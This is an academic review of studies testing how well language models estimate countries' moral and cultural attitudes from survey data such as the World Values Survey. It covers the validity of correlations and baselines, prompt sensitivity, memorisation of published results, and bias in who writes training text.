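Strimling, Krueger and Karlsson (2024), in *GPT-4's One-Dimensional Mapping of Morality*, avoided the problem by removing the differences between questions before they pooled anything. In October 2023 they asked GPT-4 to estimate how justifiable people in each of 63 countries consider 18 actions, on the survey's scale from 1 to 10. They compared the answers with the joint EVS/WVS data for 2017 to 2022. For each question, they standardised the survey scores and GPT-4's estimates separately:

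z_cq = (x_cq − x̄_q) / s_q

where s_q is the standard deviation across countries. Every question then has an average of zero, so differences between questions no longer count. In the three-country example, standardising would turn the pooled correlation from 0.90 into −1.

GPT-4's overall correlation was 0.47. The 18 within-item correlations averaged almost the same, 0.48, but ranged from 0.03 for avoiding a fare on public transport to 0.90 for homosexuality. So how well GPT-4 predicted which countries were more accepting depended heavily on the issue.

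To find out why, Strimling and colleagues used factor analysis, a method that looks for a few dimensions behind the correlations between many questions. Two dimensions together explained 78% of the variation in the survey answers, while a single dimension explained the same share in GPT-4's estimates. The loadings below show how strongly some of the actions relate to each dimension.

| Action | Survey, dimension 1 | Survey, dimension 2 | GPT-4's only dimension |
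|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 0.95 | −0.06 | 0.94 |
| Divorce | 0.91 | −0.12 | 0.97 |
| Cheating on taxes | 0.18 | 0.88 | −0.81 |
| Accepting a bribe | 0.11 | 0.97 | −0.85 |
| A man beating his wife | −0.13 | 0.94 | −0.97 |

In the survey, the correlation between countries' average scores on sex and family matters and their average scores on dishonesty and violence is only 0.14, which could be chance. In GPT-4's estimates, the correlation is −0.86, so countries estimated to be more accepting of divorce also tend to be estimated to condemn bribery and wife-beating more firmly.

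Strimling and colleagues suspected that the single dimension was how liberal or conservative a country is. They asked GPT-4 to rate each country from 0 (conservative) to 100 (extremely liberal). This rating correlated at 0.84 with the survey averages for sex and family matters, while GPT-4's estimates for the eight separate actions, averaged by country, correlated at 0.85. The detailed estimates therefore added almost nothing to the overall rating, which is a failure of discriminant validity. For violence and dishonesty, GPT-4's country averages correlated at only 0.23 with the survey.

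GPT-4 also did worse for poorer countries, with an overall correlation of 0.16 against 0.50 for richer ones. However, the type of action mattered more than income:

| Type of action | 42 high-income countries | 21 low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and family matters | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Violence and dishonesty | 0.30 | −0.16 |

Strimling and colleagues give the last figure as 0.16 in their abstract but as −0.16 in their results section (95% confidence interval −0.29 to −0.03), so the abstract is evidently missing a minus sign. GPT-4 therefore tended slightly to rank poorer countries in reverse order on violence and dishonesty.

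The survey may be partly responsible. Answers on theft, bribery and wife-beating tend to cluster near the bottom of the scale, so a national habit of avoiding extreme answers would raise all of these averages together and look like a moral dimension. A language model would be unlikely to learn such a habit from text. Nobody knows how much of the survey's second dimension comes from this habit.

### The same question for the models of 2025 and 2026

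No one appears to have repeated this analysis with newer models on the same 18 questions. The closest study is *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026), which used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios. Each scenario combined one of 15 everyday behaviours, such as laughing, flirting or reading a newspaper, with one of 10 situations. The researchers asked GPT-5 to predict each society's average rating, and later repeated the test with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

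The average within-item correlation was between 0.23 and 0.33, and correcting for noise in the survey and in the models' answers raised it only to between 0.26 and 0.40. These models are far more capable than the GPT-4 of 2023, but their correlations were lower, probably because most of the scenarios resemble fare dodging more than homosexuality. The models did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Across the 15 behaviours, accuracy correlated at 0.88 with how often respondents who saw a problem with the behaviour called it vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour, which fits GPT-4's results on sexual matters.

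The models also made societies look too similar. The spread of their estimates across societies was only 43% to 49% of the spread in the survey. A correlation doesn't measure this difference in spread. If a model shrank the differences in views on divorce to the same degree, it would put Germany and Malaysia about 1.3 points apart instead of 2.8. Within each society, the models' ratings varied more across scenarios than people's did, so the models weren't just avoiding extreme numbers.

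The survey's mostly student sample doesn't explain the weak results. In 54 societies with enough students, asking GPT-5 to predict students' answers raised the correlation between its predictions and those answers only from 0.28 to 0.30. Asking in the survey's own language helped modestly. The researchers used the same Arabic questionnaire in Algeria and Saudi Arabia, and none of the four models reproduced the difference between the two countries, whether asked in English or in Arabic.

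Results are better for some other questions. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) had Claude answer as individual respondents from the 27 EU countries and averaged the answers by country. The within-item correlations for three survey measures were 0.63, 0.65 and 0.70. With 27 countries, these estimates are imprecise, and the true correlation behind the 0.65 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.83.

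Correlations also don't show whether estimates are too high or too low overall. In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues found that models systematically overestimate people's concern for some moral values, especially care, and underestimate it for others, especially purity. According to *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026), the comparison covered 90,802 people in 48 countries and several models, including GPT-4o. The GPT models overestimated overall moral concern in countries such as the United States and Canada, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria and Morocco. The participants answered online, and people in some countries may agree more readily with any statement, so some of the gap may not be the models' error.

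### What a forecast without knowledge would score

Alignment scores need a baseline even more than correlations do, because even a blind guess can get a high one. Take the survey question from the first section, on which respondents divide 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% across four options. Someone who knows nothing about the subject could put 25% on each. The running totals of the two distributions then differ by 0.15, 0.20 and 0.15, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.5 and the score is

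1 − 0.5/3 ≈ 0.83

The model in the earlier example scored 0.93 on this question, only 0.10 more than the blind guess. Even the worst possible forecast, that everyone would choose the first option, scores 0.33.

Dividing a model's gain over the baseline by the largest possible gain makes the result easier to judge:

skill = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The model with 0.93 has a skill of 0.6. A model that only matches the guess has a skill of 0, and one that does worse has a negative skill.

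The blind guess scores differently on different questions. When Greeks rated a man beating his wife, their mean answer was 1.5 on the 10-point scale. The blind guess spreads its answers evenly, which gives a mean of 5.5, so it could score at most 1 − 4/9, or 0.56, on that question. Average alignment scores from two studies with different questions are therefore not directly comparable, and changing the mix of questions can raise a model's score even if the model stays the same.

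Beating a blind guess is also too easy a test for a claim about particular countries. The world average that Liu and colleagues used is a better baseline, and an average of the country's neighbours is better still. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tried the neighbour average with 42 questions from the European Social Survey in 30 countries. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answered as individual respondents, 685 per country, and Wang compared the simulated country means with the real ones.

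In one experiment, when Qwen received only each respondent's gender, age and year of birth, the median within-item correlation was −0.03. Adding the name of the country raised it to 0.52. Further details, such as education, household size or political views, brought no consistent improvement. An average of neighbouring countries' survey results, with no language model involved, came closer to the actual means than the models did under any prompt and ranked countries about as well. Larger models might have beaten this average. It also works unusually well in Europe, where most countries have surveyed neighbours, whereas analysts would most want text-derived estimates for countries without them.

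It also helps to know the highest score that sampling error in the survey would allow. When Wang randomly split the human respondents into two halves, the median correlation between the halves' country means was 0.98. Sampling error therefore explains almost none of the gap between 0.52 and a perfect score, although this check would not detect a bias that affects both halves alike.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) uses another baseline, this one for the relationships between answers. It compares 37 models with a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical method for generating artificial respondents whose answers are correlated like those of real ones. On how well they reproduced the correlations among 68 survey items, the copula scored 0.95, the best language model 0.81 and the median model 0.74. The copula learned from the human data, so the comparison doesn't show which method would better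 predict an unknown population, but it does show that a score well above 0.81 is possible. The models' answers were too coherent, merging attitudes that people keep separate, much as GPT-4 merged sexual morality with honesty.

The choice of distance measure can matter as much as the baseline. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) scored the same model answers against a survey of experts in two ways. The models looked close to the experts on Jensen-Shannon divergence, but most looked far away on a score based on chi-square, and their ranking changed. A chi-square measure divides each squared error by the expected share, so errors on rare answers count heavily. If 1% of people choose an option and a model predicts 11%, that option alone adds 0.1²/0.01, or 1, to the total.

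Agreement on averages can hide errors in the spread of answers. *Beyond Averages* (2026) describes models that reproduced differences between groups reasonably well but not the spread within them. Asking the models to reason first made the spread narrower. *EvalMORAAL* found that reasoning improves agreement with survey means, but the same prompt could improve the estimate of a country's mean while making the estimated distribution less accurate.

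### Two critiques of how researchers question models

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tested how much a model's agreement with a survey depends on technical choices. The study used 143 WVS questions in English, German and Czech to test four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, EuroLLM and Qwen families. Libovický compared the models' answers with those of people in the United States, Britain, Germany, Czechia, Iran and China.

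The models either gave a number straight away or explained their reasoning first. Libovický also varied how the models chose each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the answer is the same every time. Sampling picks tokens partly at random, so researchers can repeat the question to get a distribution of answers.

The differences between countries give a scale for judging these results. With all answers converted to a range from 0 to 1, the mean squared difference between national averages was 0.009 for the United States and Britain and 0.069 for Germany and Iran. When Mistral reasoned first and Libovický sampled its answers, its difference from the American averages was 0.022, about as large as the differences between Western countries. With the same prompt and greedy decoding, it was 0.188, far larger than the difference between Germany and Iran. A researcher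 could have concluded that Mistral closely resembles Americans or that it resembles them less than Iranians do, depending only on the decoding method.

Agreement on single questions also hid a difference in how answers to different questions are related. People who want religion to play a larger part in society, for example, may also tend to hold traditional views about mothers and work. Libovický calculated the correlation between every pair of questions across human respondents, did the same across repeated conversations with each model, and measured the distance between the two tables of correlations. Between human populations, this self-correlation distance ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. For the Mistral setup that came closest to American averages, it was 1.62, and the model's answers were much more strongly correlated with each other than people's are.

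This comparison treats repeated conversations with a model as if they were different people, which is debatable when the prompt doesn't describe a person. If there were fewer conversations than human respondents, random noise would also add to the distance. The effect of decoding doesn't depend on either assumption. Libovický recommends letting models reason, sampling at least 100 answers (most earlier studies used one to ten) and reporting several measures.

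Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, examined the practice of placing models on the cultural map. They put its ten questions to 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, several Chinese models and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic. Each model answered under 30 introductory prompts, which combined ten descriptions of an ordinary person with a neutral, friendly or combative tone. To measure random variation, they also repeated one prompt ten times. For each model m and question q, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

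NSR(m, q) = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

In this formula, σ_seed is the standard deviation of answers to the repeated prompt, σ_prompt is the standard deviation across the 30 prompts, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to the question. A ratio above 1 means a model's own answers vary more than the average answers differ between models.

That was the case for 49 of the 117 combinations they could calculate, or 42%. Abortion was the least reliable question, with a median ratio of 1.38. A larger model wasn't necessarily steadier, since GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions and the smaller GPT-4o mini's on only two.

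Changing only the prompt's tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the map, about the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 under neutral prompts. Mistral moved the most, while one Qwen model moved by no more than 0.11. With neutral prompts, every model that Nguyen and Ahmad could place was in the self-expression half of the map. That broad result looks reliable, but finer claims about which country a model most resembles don't.

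The 42% is probably too high as a measure of unreliability. Nguyen and Ahmad add the two kinds of noise together, but independent errors partly cancel out. If each had a standard deviation of 0.6 and the signal were 1, adding them would give a ratio of 1.2, while the usual formula for independent errors would give 0.85. The denominator also measures differences between models, not between countries. If all 12 models gave nearly the same answer, the ratio could be large even if that answer was steady enough to distinguish Sweden from Morocco.

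Refusals can also leave a model without a position on the map. Llama 3.1 8B did not answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under any of the prompts, and AceGPT did not answer the one on national pride. Rewording a question to get around a refusal can make the answers less reliable. When the researchers asked about "the role of God" instead of the importance of God, the question became the least reliable of the ten. Nguyen and Ahmad point out that passing their test would show only that a model answers consistently, not that its answers measure culture.

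Other work suggests that such sensitivity is common. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' moral choices could change when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". In Wang's study, Qwen ranked countries backwards on some questions when the prompt gave only a range of numbers, but not when it described the two ends of the scale in words. A strong negative correlation may therefore mean that a model reversed the scale.

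A prompt that changes a model's answers a lot does not necessarily make them better estimates. When Wedgwood and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to forecast how someone from a country would answer, its answers moved by an average of 0.261 from those it gave to the plain English prompt, but ended up only 0.073 closer to the survey.

Agreement scores vary with the prompt, so researchers can inflate published agreement by trying many prompts and reporting the best. If a model has no relevant knowledge, its within-item correlations across 55 countries will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.14, and the best of 20 unrelated prompts would be expected to reach about 0.25. Real prompts usually produce related answers, so the effect would be smaller, but it may not be negligible. Ramezani and Xu, for example, put the sentence pattern that worked best in their main results and the weaker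 one in an appendix. They disclosed this, but a fairer test would choose the prompt using one set of countries and report the agreement for another.

### Recalling a survey instead of estimating opinion

WVS results have been public for years in data files, reports and news stories, so models were very probably trained on many of them. If a model has memorized the German average of 7.4 for divorce and repeats it, it matches the survey perfectly, but that match is not evidence that anyone could infer German attitudes from what Germans write. For a country without a survey, the model would have no memorized average to repeat, so we couldn't use its accuracy for Germany to predict its accuracy there.

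Recall doesn't have to be exact to inflate a score. Strimling and colleagues argue that GPT-4 was probably not relying on WVS data because none of its 18 within-item correlations was perfect. This is weak evidence, because a model might have retained only a rough ranking from a news story. A correlation of 0.90 for homosexuality, a frequent subject of international comparisons, is about what such a ranking would produce, though good general knowledge of the countries could produce it too. GPT-3's failure to reproduce Pew's published ratings is better evidence against exact recall, but it doesn't rule out rough recall.

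The cleanest test uses results that nobody had published when the model's training ended. The eighth wave of the WVS offers an opportunity, because researchers can record models' estimates before the international file comes out. But a high correlation with the new wave wouldn't be enough. Differences between countries change slowly, so a model that repeated wave 7 exactly would probably also match wave 8 well. The estimates should have to predict the changes:

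predicted change = estimate − wave 7 mean
actual change = wave 8 mean − wave 7 mean

A model that only repeats wave 7 would predict no change anywhere. The wave 7 mean appears in both lines, so its sampling error would make the two changes correlate slightly even if the model had no skill. Analysts would need to allow for that.

In Kenya, for example, the share of people who call divorce unacceptable fell from 59% in 2013 to 30% in 2025. If a model trained before Pew published the new figure estimated about 60%, it could be repeating the old survey. An estimate near 30% would suggest that it had picked up the change from other text. A match in one country could easily be luck, so the test would need many countries.

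New questions also help, because no one can have published the answers. Wang describes earlier work by Cao and colleagues in which models specialised for survey prediction performed worse on questions they had not seen. Researchers can also calculate results that are unlikely to have been published, such as the average rating of divorce among Greek women over 60 in small towns. If a model were accurate for national averages but poor for groups like this, recall would be one explanation, although small groups are harder to predict anyway.

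Training a model on survey answers makes recall part of the design, so what the test shows depends on which answers the researchers hold back. When Ramezani and Xu held back single country-topic pairs, their GPT-2 had still seen the same countries on other topics and the same topics in other countries. An analyst could fill in such a gap without a language model:

estimate for country c on topic q = average of c + average of q − overall average

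Leaving out whole countries is stricter, but if Sweden is in the training data, a model can predict Norway fairly well by giving both countries similar scores. Leaving out whole topics was the hardest test for GPT-2, but that result is based on only four topics.

Sometimes the training data and the test come from the same survey. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) trains models on a random sample of a survey's respondents and scores them against the distribution for the full survey. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can reduce the number of interviews needed, but a random sample is already a good estimate by itself. With 500 respondents, a share of 50% has a standard error of only 2.2 percentage points, so a high score is evidence for the model only if it beats the score of the sample it was trained on. To test whether text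 reveals the attitudes of an unsurveyed public, researchers would have to leave an entire region out of the training data, including every neighbour that could stand in for the missing country.

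## Who writes text and who answers surveys

Text can reveal the attitudes of an unsurveyed public only if members of that public wrote some of it or other people described them accurately. A survey team decides whom to approach and records who refuses, but nobody draws a sample of writers. People write because they are able to, they want to and someone will publish their work, and any of these may depend on their moral attitudes, such as their views on divorce.

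### From a whole public to a training set

Much of language models' training text comes from the web, so people who are offline contribute almost none of it directly. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 76% of the world's population uses the internet, with 93% online in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. The gaps between city dwellers and rural people (82% and 63%) and between men and women (79% and 74%) are narrower. Adults who can't read or write are mostly missing from this text too, even if they watch videos on a phone. A WVS interviewer, by contrast, can read the questions aloud to someone with no phone or schooling.

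People who do write online may use a language that is rare in a model's training data. The 2025 paper *Do You Know About My Nation?* cites developers' disclosures that 89.7% of the text used to train Meta's Llama 2 was English and only about 2% was in other human languages. For Llama 3 the multilingual share was about 8%, and OpenAI never published the figures for GPT-4. Liu and colleagues explain that the WVS translates its questionnaire into every language that is the first language of at least 15% of a country's population, so members of smaller groups may have to answer in another language. Surveys therefore have a language gap too, but it is much smaller than the one in Llama 2's training data.

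The people who post on a platform can also differ greatly from its users as a whole. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, compared the two groups on X (formerly Twitter) using two rounds of the American National Election Studies, a national survey of US citizens. When Törnberg weighted users by how often they posted, Democratic voters led Republican voters by about 45 percentage points in 2020. By 2024, Republican voters had a small lead, a swing of about 50 points, although the platform's users as a whole still leaned slightly Democratic. The national popular vote moved by about 6 points between the same two elections, so judging American opinion by the posts would have greatly overstated how much it changed.

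The exact size of the swing is uncertain, because respondents reported their own posting and Törnberg converted their answers into rough monthly counts. The survey also leaves out non-citizens, prisoners, people in long-term care and anyone without a fixed address, and it reaches too few people who speak neither English nor Spanish. Törnberg can at least list these groups, whereas the compiler of a corpus usually doesn't know who is missing from it.

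Many people who post avoid moral topics or say something other than what they think. *Silence and Noise* (Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 390 social media users and interviewed 20 about how their public opinions differed from their private ones. Users were less likely to give an opinion if they had large audiences, seldom posted or expected little support. Those who did give one often adjusted it towards what they took to be the group's norm. The topics included religion and social justice but not divorce, and self-reports from 390 people can't represent any country. An opponent of divorce who stays silent leaves one opposing view out of the text, and one who pretends to approve also adds an approving view. Survey respondents shade their answers too, but they are speaking to a single stranger, whereas a post may reach the writer's employer and relatives.

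Only some text then reaches developers' training data. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb, a large public collection of web text for training language models, for pages from state-funded media. Among the English pages they found, the share from outlets whose governments control what they publish rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Part of the rise came around 2016, when the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. The later jump came mostly because independent publishers blocked the programs that collect web pages. Their journalists presumably kept writing as before, but much less of their work reached the training data.

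The 93% depends somewhat on how outlets are labelled. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 classification to every year, and the US agency behind Voice of America had just moved into the controlled group. With the 2022 labels, the share rises from 33% to 82%. State media of both kinds made up only 0.19% of all English pages in 2025, so they can't have much effect on English text as a whole. They matter far more in languages with little text online. State media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the collection, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian. In Uyghur and Belarusian, about three-fifths of those pages come from controlled outlets.

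For older periods, the text must also have survived in a library that later scanned it. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that 97.68% of the model's training text comes from the collections of Harvard Library, with a tilt towards books published in the United States.

The last source of distortion is that anyone can write about Greeks, whereas only people who live in Greece answer the Greek survey. Few studies seem to measure directly how much text about a country comes from outsiders, and the nearest evidence concerns images. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) cites earlier work which found that web images from African countries often reflect Western perspectives. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) compared image captions in French, German, Spanish and Japanese. The countries mentioned varied by language, but the ten largest economies still accounted for a substantial share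 of the mentions. Collecting text in more languages therefore helps, but captions in these languages are still quite likely to be about rich countries.

Governments write some of the text for foreign readers. State outlets in Singapore have 4.61 million English pages in the collection that Li and colleagues studied, almost twice as many as China's. When the researchers gave models a country's state media to consult on territorial disputes, the models' answers moved towards that country's claims. English-language outlets, which mainly address foreign readers, had the strongest effect. A model could pick up a government's official picture of family life in the same way, though territorial disputes differ from moral attitudes. Text in a local language can also come from foreign institutions. State-funded media supply 7% of web text in Hausa, a West African language, and nearly all of that comes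 from editorially independent broadcasters, presumably including Britain's BBC.

### What participation does to the approving share

A short formula shows how much all this can matter. Let p be the share of writers who approve of divorce, a the average number of posts by an approving writer, and d the average number by an opposing one. Then

approving share of text = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·d)

Suppose that 40% of a public approve of divorce but 70% of its writers do. If approving and opposing writers post equally often, 70% of the posts are approving. That share rises to 1.4 / (1.4 + 0.3), or 82%, if approvers post twice as often as opponents, and falls to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.6), or 54%, if opponents post twice as often as approvers. The same public could produce any of these three figures, and even the lowest is 14 points above its actual approval rate.

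The steps are easier to combine as ratios:

approving posts / opposing posts = (approvers / opponents in the public) × r₁ × r₂ × …

Each r is the ratio of approvers' to opponents' chances of getting past one step, or of how much they write. The public in the example has 0.67 approvers for every opponent. Approvers are 3.5 times as likely to become writers, which raises their share from 40% of the public to 70% of writers, and they then post twice as often. Multiplying 0.67 by 3.5 and by 2 gives 4.67 approving posts for each opposing one, so 82% of posts approve. Small skews can also combine into a large shift. Five steps that each favour approvers by a factor of only 1.3 would turn 40% into 71%.

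An analyst who has only the posts cannot tell which public produced the 82%. It could be a public where 82% approve and everyone is equally vocal, the public above where 40% approve and the combined factor is 7, or a public where 90% approve and each opponent writes nearly twice as much as each approver. Collecting ten times as many posts would only make the estimate of the 82% more precise, because that one figure depends on two unknowns, approval and participation. To recover the attitude, the analyst needs information about participation from outside the text.

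Comparisons between countries could still be valid if the combined factor were the same everywhere. A factor of 7 in every country would exaggerate approval but leave the countries in the right order. If the factor varies, the order can be wrong. In a second country where 60% of the public approve and the factor is only 1.5, 69% of the text would be approving, so the country would look less accepting than the first when it is actually more accepting. The factor probably does vary, because it depends partly on how risky it is to voice each opinion. That risk differs between countries and is likely to be related to the attitude itself. The reversal on X suggests that the factor can also change within a few years in one country.

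The formula generously assumes that every writer takes a side and expresses their real view. If one in five opponents posts approval instead, the 70% rises to 76%, even when both sides post equally often.

### Whose answers the models come closest to

If selection matters, elicited estimates should be more accurate for publics that produce more text. Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* with 94 WVS questions and 21 country-language pairs, such as Kenya and Swahili. They asked two OpenAI models to answer as a citizen of each country, in the paired language, and compared the error rates with each language's share of the world's websites. That share accounted for 72% of the variation in error rate for GPT-4 Turbo and 44% for the newer GPT-4o. GPT-4o's error rate was more than five times as high for the languages with the fewest websites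 as for those with the most.

Kazemi and colleagues' method of counting errors may have widened the gap. They counted an answer as wrong if it missed the survey average by at least 50% of that average. On a scale from 1 to 10, a model could miss an average of 8 by almost 4 points and still be counted right, but it would be counted wrong if it missed an average of 2 by 1 point. On questions like divorce, publics that condemn more have lower averages, so a model's answers would be counted wrong more often there even if they were just as close. The researchers also dropped Mandarin, which had an unusually high error rate for a language with so many speakers. The models are old and there are only 21 data points, so the direction of the result is more credible than the percentages.

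Jian, Mou and colleagues covered far more countries in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026). They had nine open models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, answer 160 WVS questions as members of 2,420 groups in 59 countries, such as women aged 18 to 24 in Egypt. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's distribution of answers and the group's. For most models, accuracy was significantly higher in countries with higher incomes, more internet users and better governance. It was highest for Australia, North America and Europe, and lower for Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. The main patterns held when they used a second international survey.

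About 60% of Americans and over 95% of Iraqis say they trust their family completely, but GLM-4-9B, the most accurate of the nine models, estimated around 40% for both. On more than half of the questions, its simulated Iraqi answers were closer to those of real Americans than to those of real Iraqis. This would be expected if the model filled gaps in its Iraqi text with American text. But the error on the family question could also arise because the model spreads its answers too widely, since it was wrong about Americans too and such a model always does worst where nearly everyone agrees.

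The differences between countries were also modest. Even for GLM-4-9B, one of the more uneven models, the standard deviation of country scores was about 5% of their average. The models tested were small or older open models, so the gaps may be a different size in the best models of 2026.

Wightman and colleagues used newer commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and looked inside countries. They asked each model the questions of the European Social Survey in English, without naming any population, and measured how close its usual answer came to each respondent's. Their results therefore describe whom the models resemble by default. Averaged over ten models, the gaps were as follows:

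| Groups compared (better match first) | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.090 |
| Protestants, and Muslims or Eastern Orthodox Christians | 0.051 |
| Most and least comfortable on household income | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |

On a question with ten options, the difference between Sweden and Bulgaria is about 0.9 of a step. Scores also rose with education and interest in politics. On average, the models matched the youngest and oldest respondents worst, but this result came from combining models with opposite age patterns, so it does not support a general rule about age.

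Most of these findings are what one would expect if educated, well-off people write more of the text, but two are not. People who spent the most time online matched the models better than average, but so did people who spent the least. People living on farms or in the countryside matched better than those living elsewhere, although rural people are less often online. Political interest and religion may affect the match because they shape opinions directly. Some of the questions concern gender equality and same-sex couples, on which most of the models either refused to answer or supported equal rights. Such default answers may be due as much to later training as to who wrote the text.

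Gao, Feng and Jahng (2025), in *Implicit bias in digital health*, made the most direct comparison, between WVS respondents who use the internet and those who don't. For GPT-5 with English prompts, the median score was 0.63 for users and 0.58 for non-users, and two Chinese models showed similar gaps. Two inconsistencies in the paper call for caution. Gao and colleagues state that they used the versions available in May 2024, more than a year before OpenAI released GPT-5, and they mention wave 6 as the source of the question about internet use but analyse wave 7. Even if the numbers are right, the comparison doesn't separate internet use from the fact that people who are offline tend to be older, poorer and less educated. Most of the models also matched people over 50 better than younger people, which fits poorly with the idea that being online is what matters.

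Together, these studies make it very likely that text-derived estimates are worse for poorer countries and for populations with little text online, but they are much weaker evidence about why. Wealth, schooling, internet use, English and liberal views on family life tend to go together across countries, and none of the studies varied the amount of text while holding these factors fixed.

Jian and colleagues came closer with an experiment that also used Llama 2. They tested versions that other developers had trained further on text in Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Thai or Turkish. Average accuracy improved for all six language groups, so text does matter. But the Arabic version's accuracy rose by 3.4% for Morocco and fell by 1.2% for Jordan. Extra text in a shared language evidently doesn't improve accuracy equally for all the publics that speak it, and the writers of the Arabic text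 may not have been Jordanian.

### Text that people read

News is an attractive alternative because far more people read it than write it, so a news corpus might reflect its audience's opinions, whoever the journalists are. Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023), in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, tested this on coverage from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They trained BERT further on one week of coronavirus stories from a single outlet, such as CNN, Fox News or The New York Times. Then they gave it a survey question as a sentence with a gap, for instance whether closing most businesses was "necessary" or "unnecessary", and measured how much more likely the further training had made each word. They compared the results with the survey answers of Americans who named that outlet as their main source of news.

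The correlation was 0.46, compared with 0.27 for BERT without training on the news. It was higher where the text was closer to what people had read or heard. Of those who relied on The New York Times, 59% got their news mainly from the web, and web articles gave a correlation of 0.54. Of those who relied on Fox News, only 22% got their news mainly from the web, and the correlation was 0.38. With so few questions, chance could explain that difference. Chu and colleagues also found that the model's score predicted answers significantly better (in the statistical sense) in audiences that followed coronavirus news very closely. A model of the news therefore works best for people who follow the news most closely, which is another form of selection.

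It also works only for some opinions. On 22 questions about the economy, the correlation fell to 0.10. It was 0.38 for questions about how the country had been doing, but −0.27 for questions about how respondents themselves had been doing. (The paper prints the second figure without its minus sign, although the confidence interval runs from −0.38 to −0.14.) Some of the weakness may come from the data, since nobody had asked these respondents what news they followed and the researchers had to infer it from the habits of people of similar age, education and so on.

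Still, the pattern makes sense, because most people could learn about a new virus only from the news, but they know their own finances first-hand. Opinions about divorce are probably more like opinions about personal finances. People can draw on their parents, marriages and often a religion, and they held their views long before this week's articles. No one seems to have tried the method on moral attitudes across countries.

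### Correcting for who writes

The simplest correction is to count authors instead of posts. If each person in the example counts once, the 82% falls back to 70%. This removes the effect of prolific writers with little extra work, and any analyst with account names can do it. It does not correct for people who never post, so it cannot bring the estimate below 70%. It also cannot be applied when questioning a finished language model, which has no record of how many people wrote the text that produced a pattern.

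Reweighting by known traits goes a step further. The analyst sorts the authors into groups, such as religious and secular people, and calculates

corrected share = Σ W_g · p_g

where W_g is group g's share of the adult population and p_g is the approving share of its writers. Suppose that half the public are secular, of whom 65% approve of divorce, and half are devout, of whom 15% do. Overall, 40% approve. Among writers, 80% are secular and 75% of those approve, while 50% of the devout writers approve, which gives the familiar 70%. Weighting the two groups equally brings this down to 62.5%. The correction has fixed the balance between secular and devout people, but three-quarters of the error is still there, because the devout people who write about divorce are unlike the ones who don't.

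Survey weights for non-response have the same limitation, but a survey team starts from a random sample and knows roughly how many people refused. An analyst of text usually has to guess an author's age, education and religion from the text, and can't do even that for most web pages.

Wightman and colleagues provide indirect evidence on how much adjusting for such traits would help. They reweighted survey respondents so that every country had a similar mix of age, education, income, religion and other characteristics. If these traits explained why the models match Swedes better than Bulgarians, the differences between countries should have shrunk, but they barely did. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241. Country alone explained at least as much of the variation between individuals as all 15 traits together. The study reweighted survey respondents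 rather than writers, but it suggests that weighting one country's writers by the usual traits won't make them resemble another country's public.

Researchers can avoid guessing by collecting text from people who have also answered a survey. In *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021) asked respondents for their Twitter names at the end of a large online survey in the United States during the pandemic, and 14% gave them. Of the 15,160 valid accounts, about half had ever tweeted and 1,338 had tweeted about vaccines. That is at most about 1.2% of the original respondents, even though vaccines dominated the news for a year, and the share would surely be smaller for divorce.

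Joseph and colleagues then read 1,372 of the tweets and judged whether each author was for, against or neutral. When the readers and the survey both put a person on one side, they usually agreed. Agreement was over 90% for opponents of vaccines, masks and lockdowns, and for supporters of Donald Trump. But the readers almost never recognised people who were neutral in the survey. By the survey's definition, 44% of respondents were neutral about vaccines and 37% about lockdowns, so the readers missed a very large part of the public. On divorce, the same problem would mean missing people like the 298 Germans who chose 5 on the 10-point scale.

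Some disagreements between tweets and survey answers came from what the tweets were about. Parents complained that teaching their children at home was exhausting, and a reader could easily mistake this for opposition to lockdowns, which many of these parents supported. A reader could misread complaints about a bitter divorce in the same way. In other cases, people had changed their minds between the survey and the tweet, or would tell one audience something they would not tell the other. Joseph and colleagues conclude that neither source is simply the better measure.

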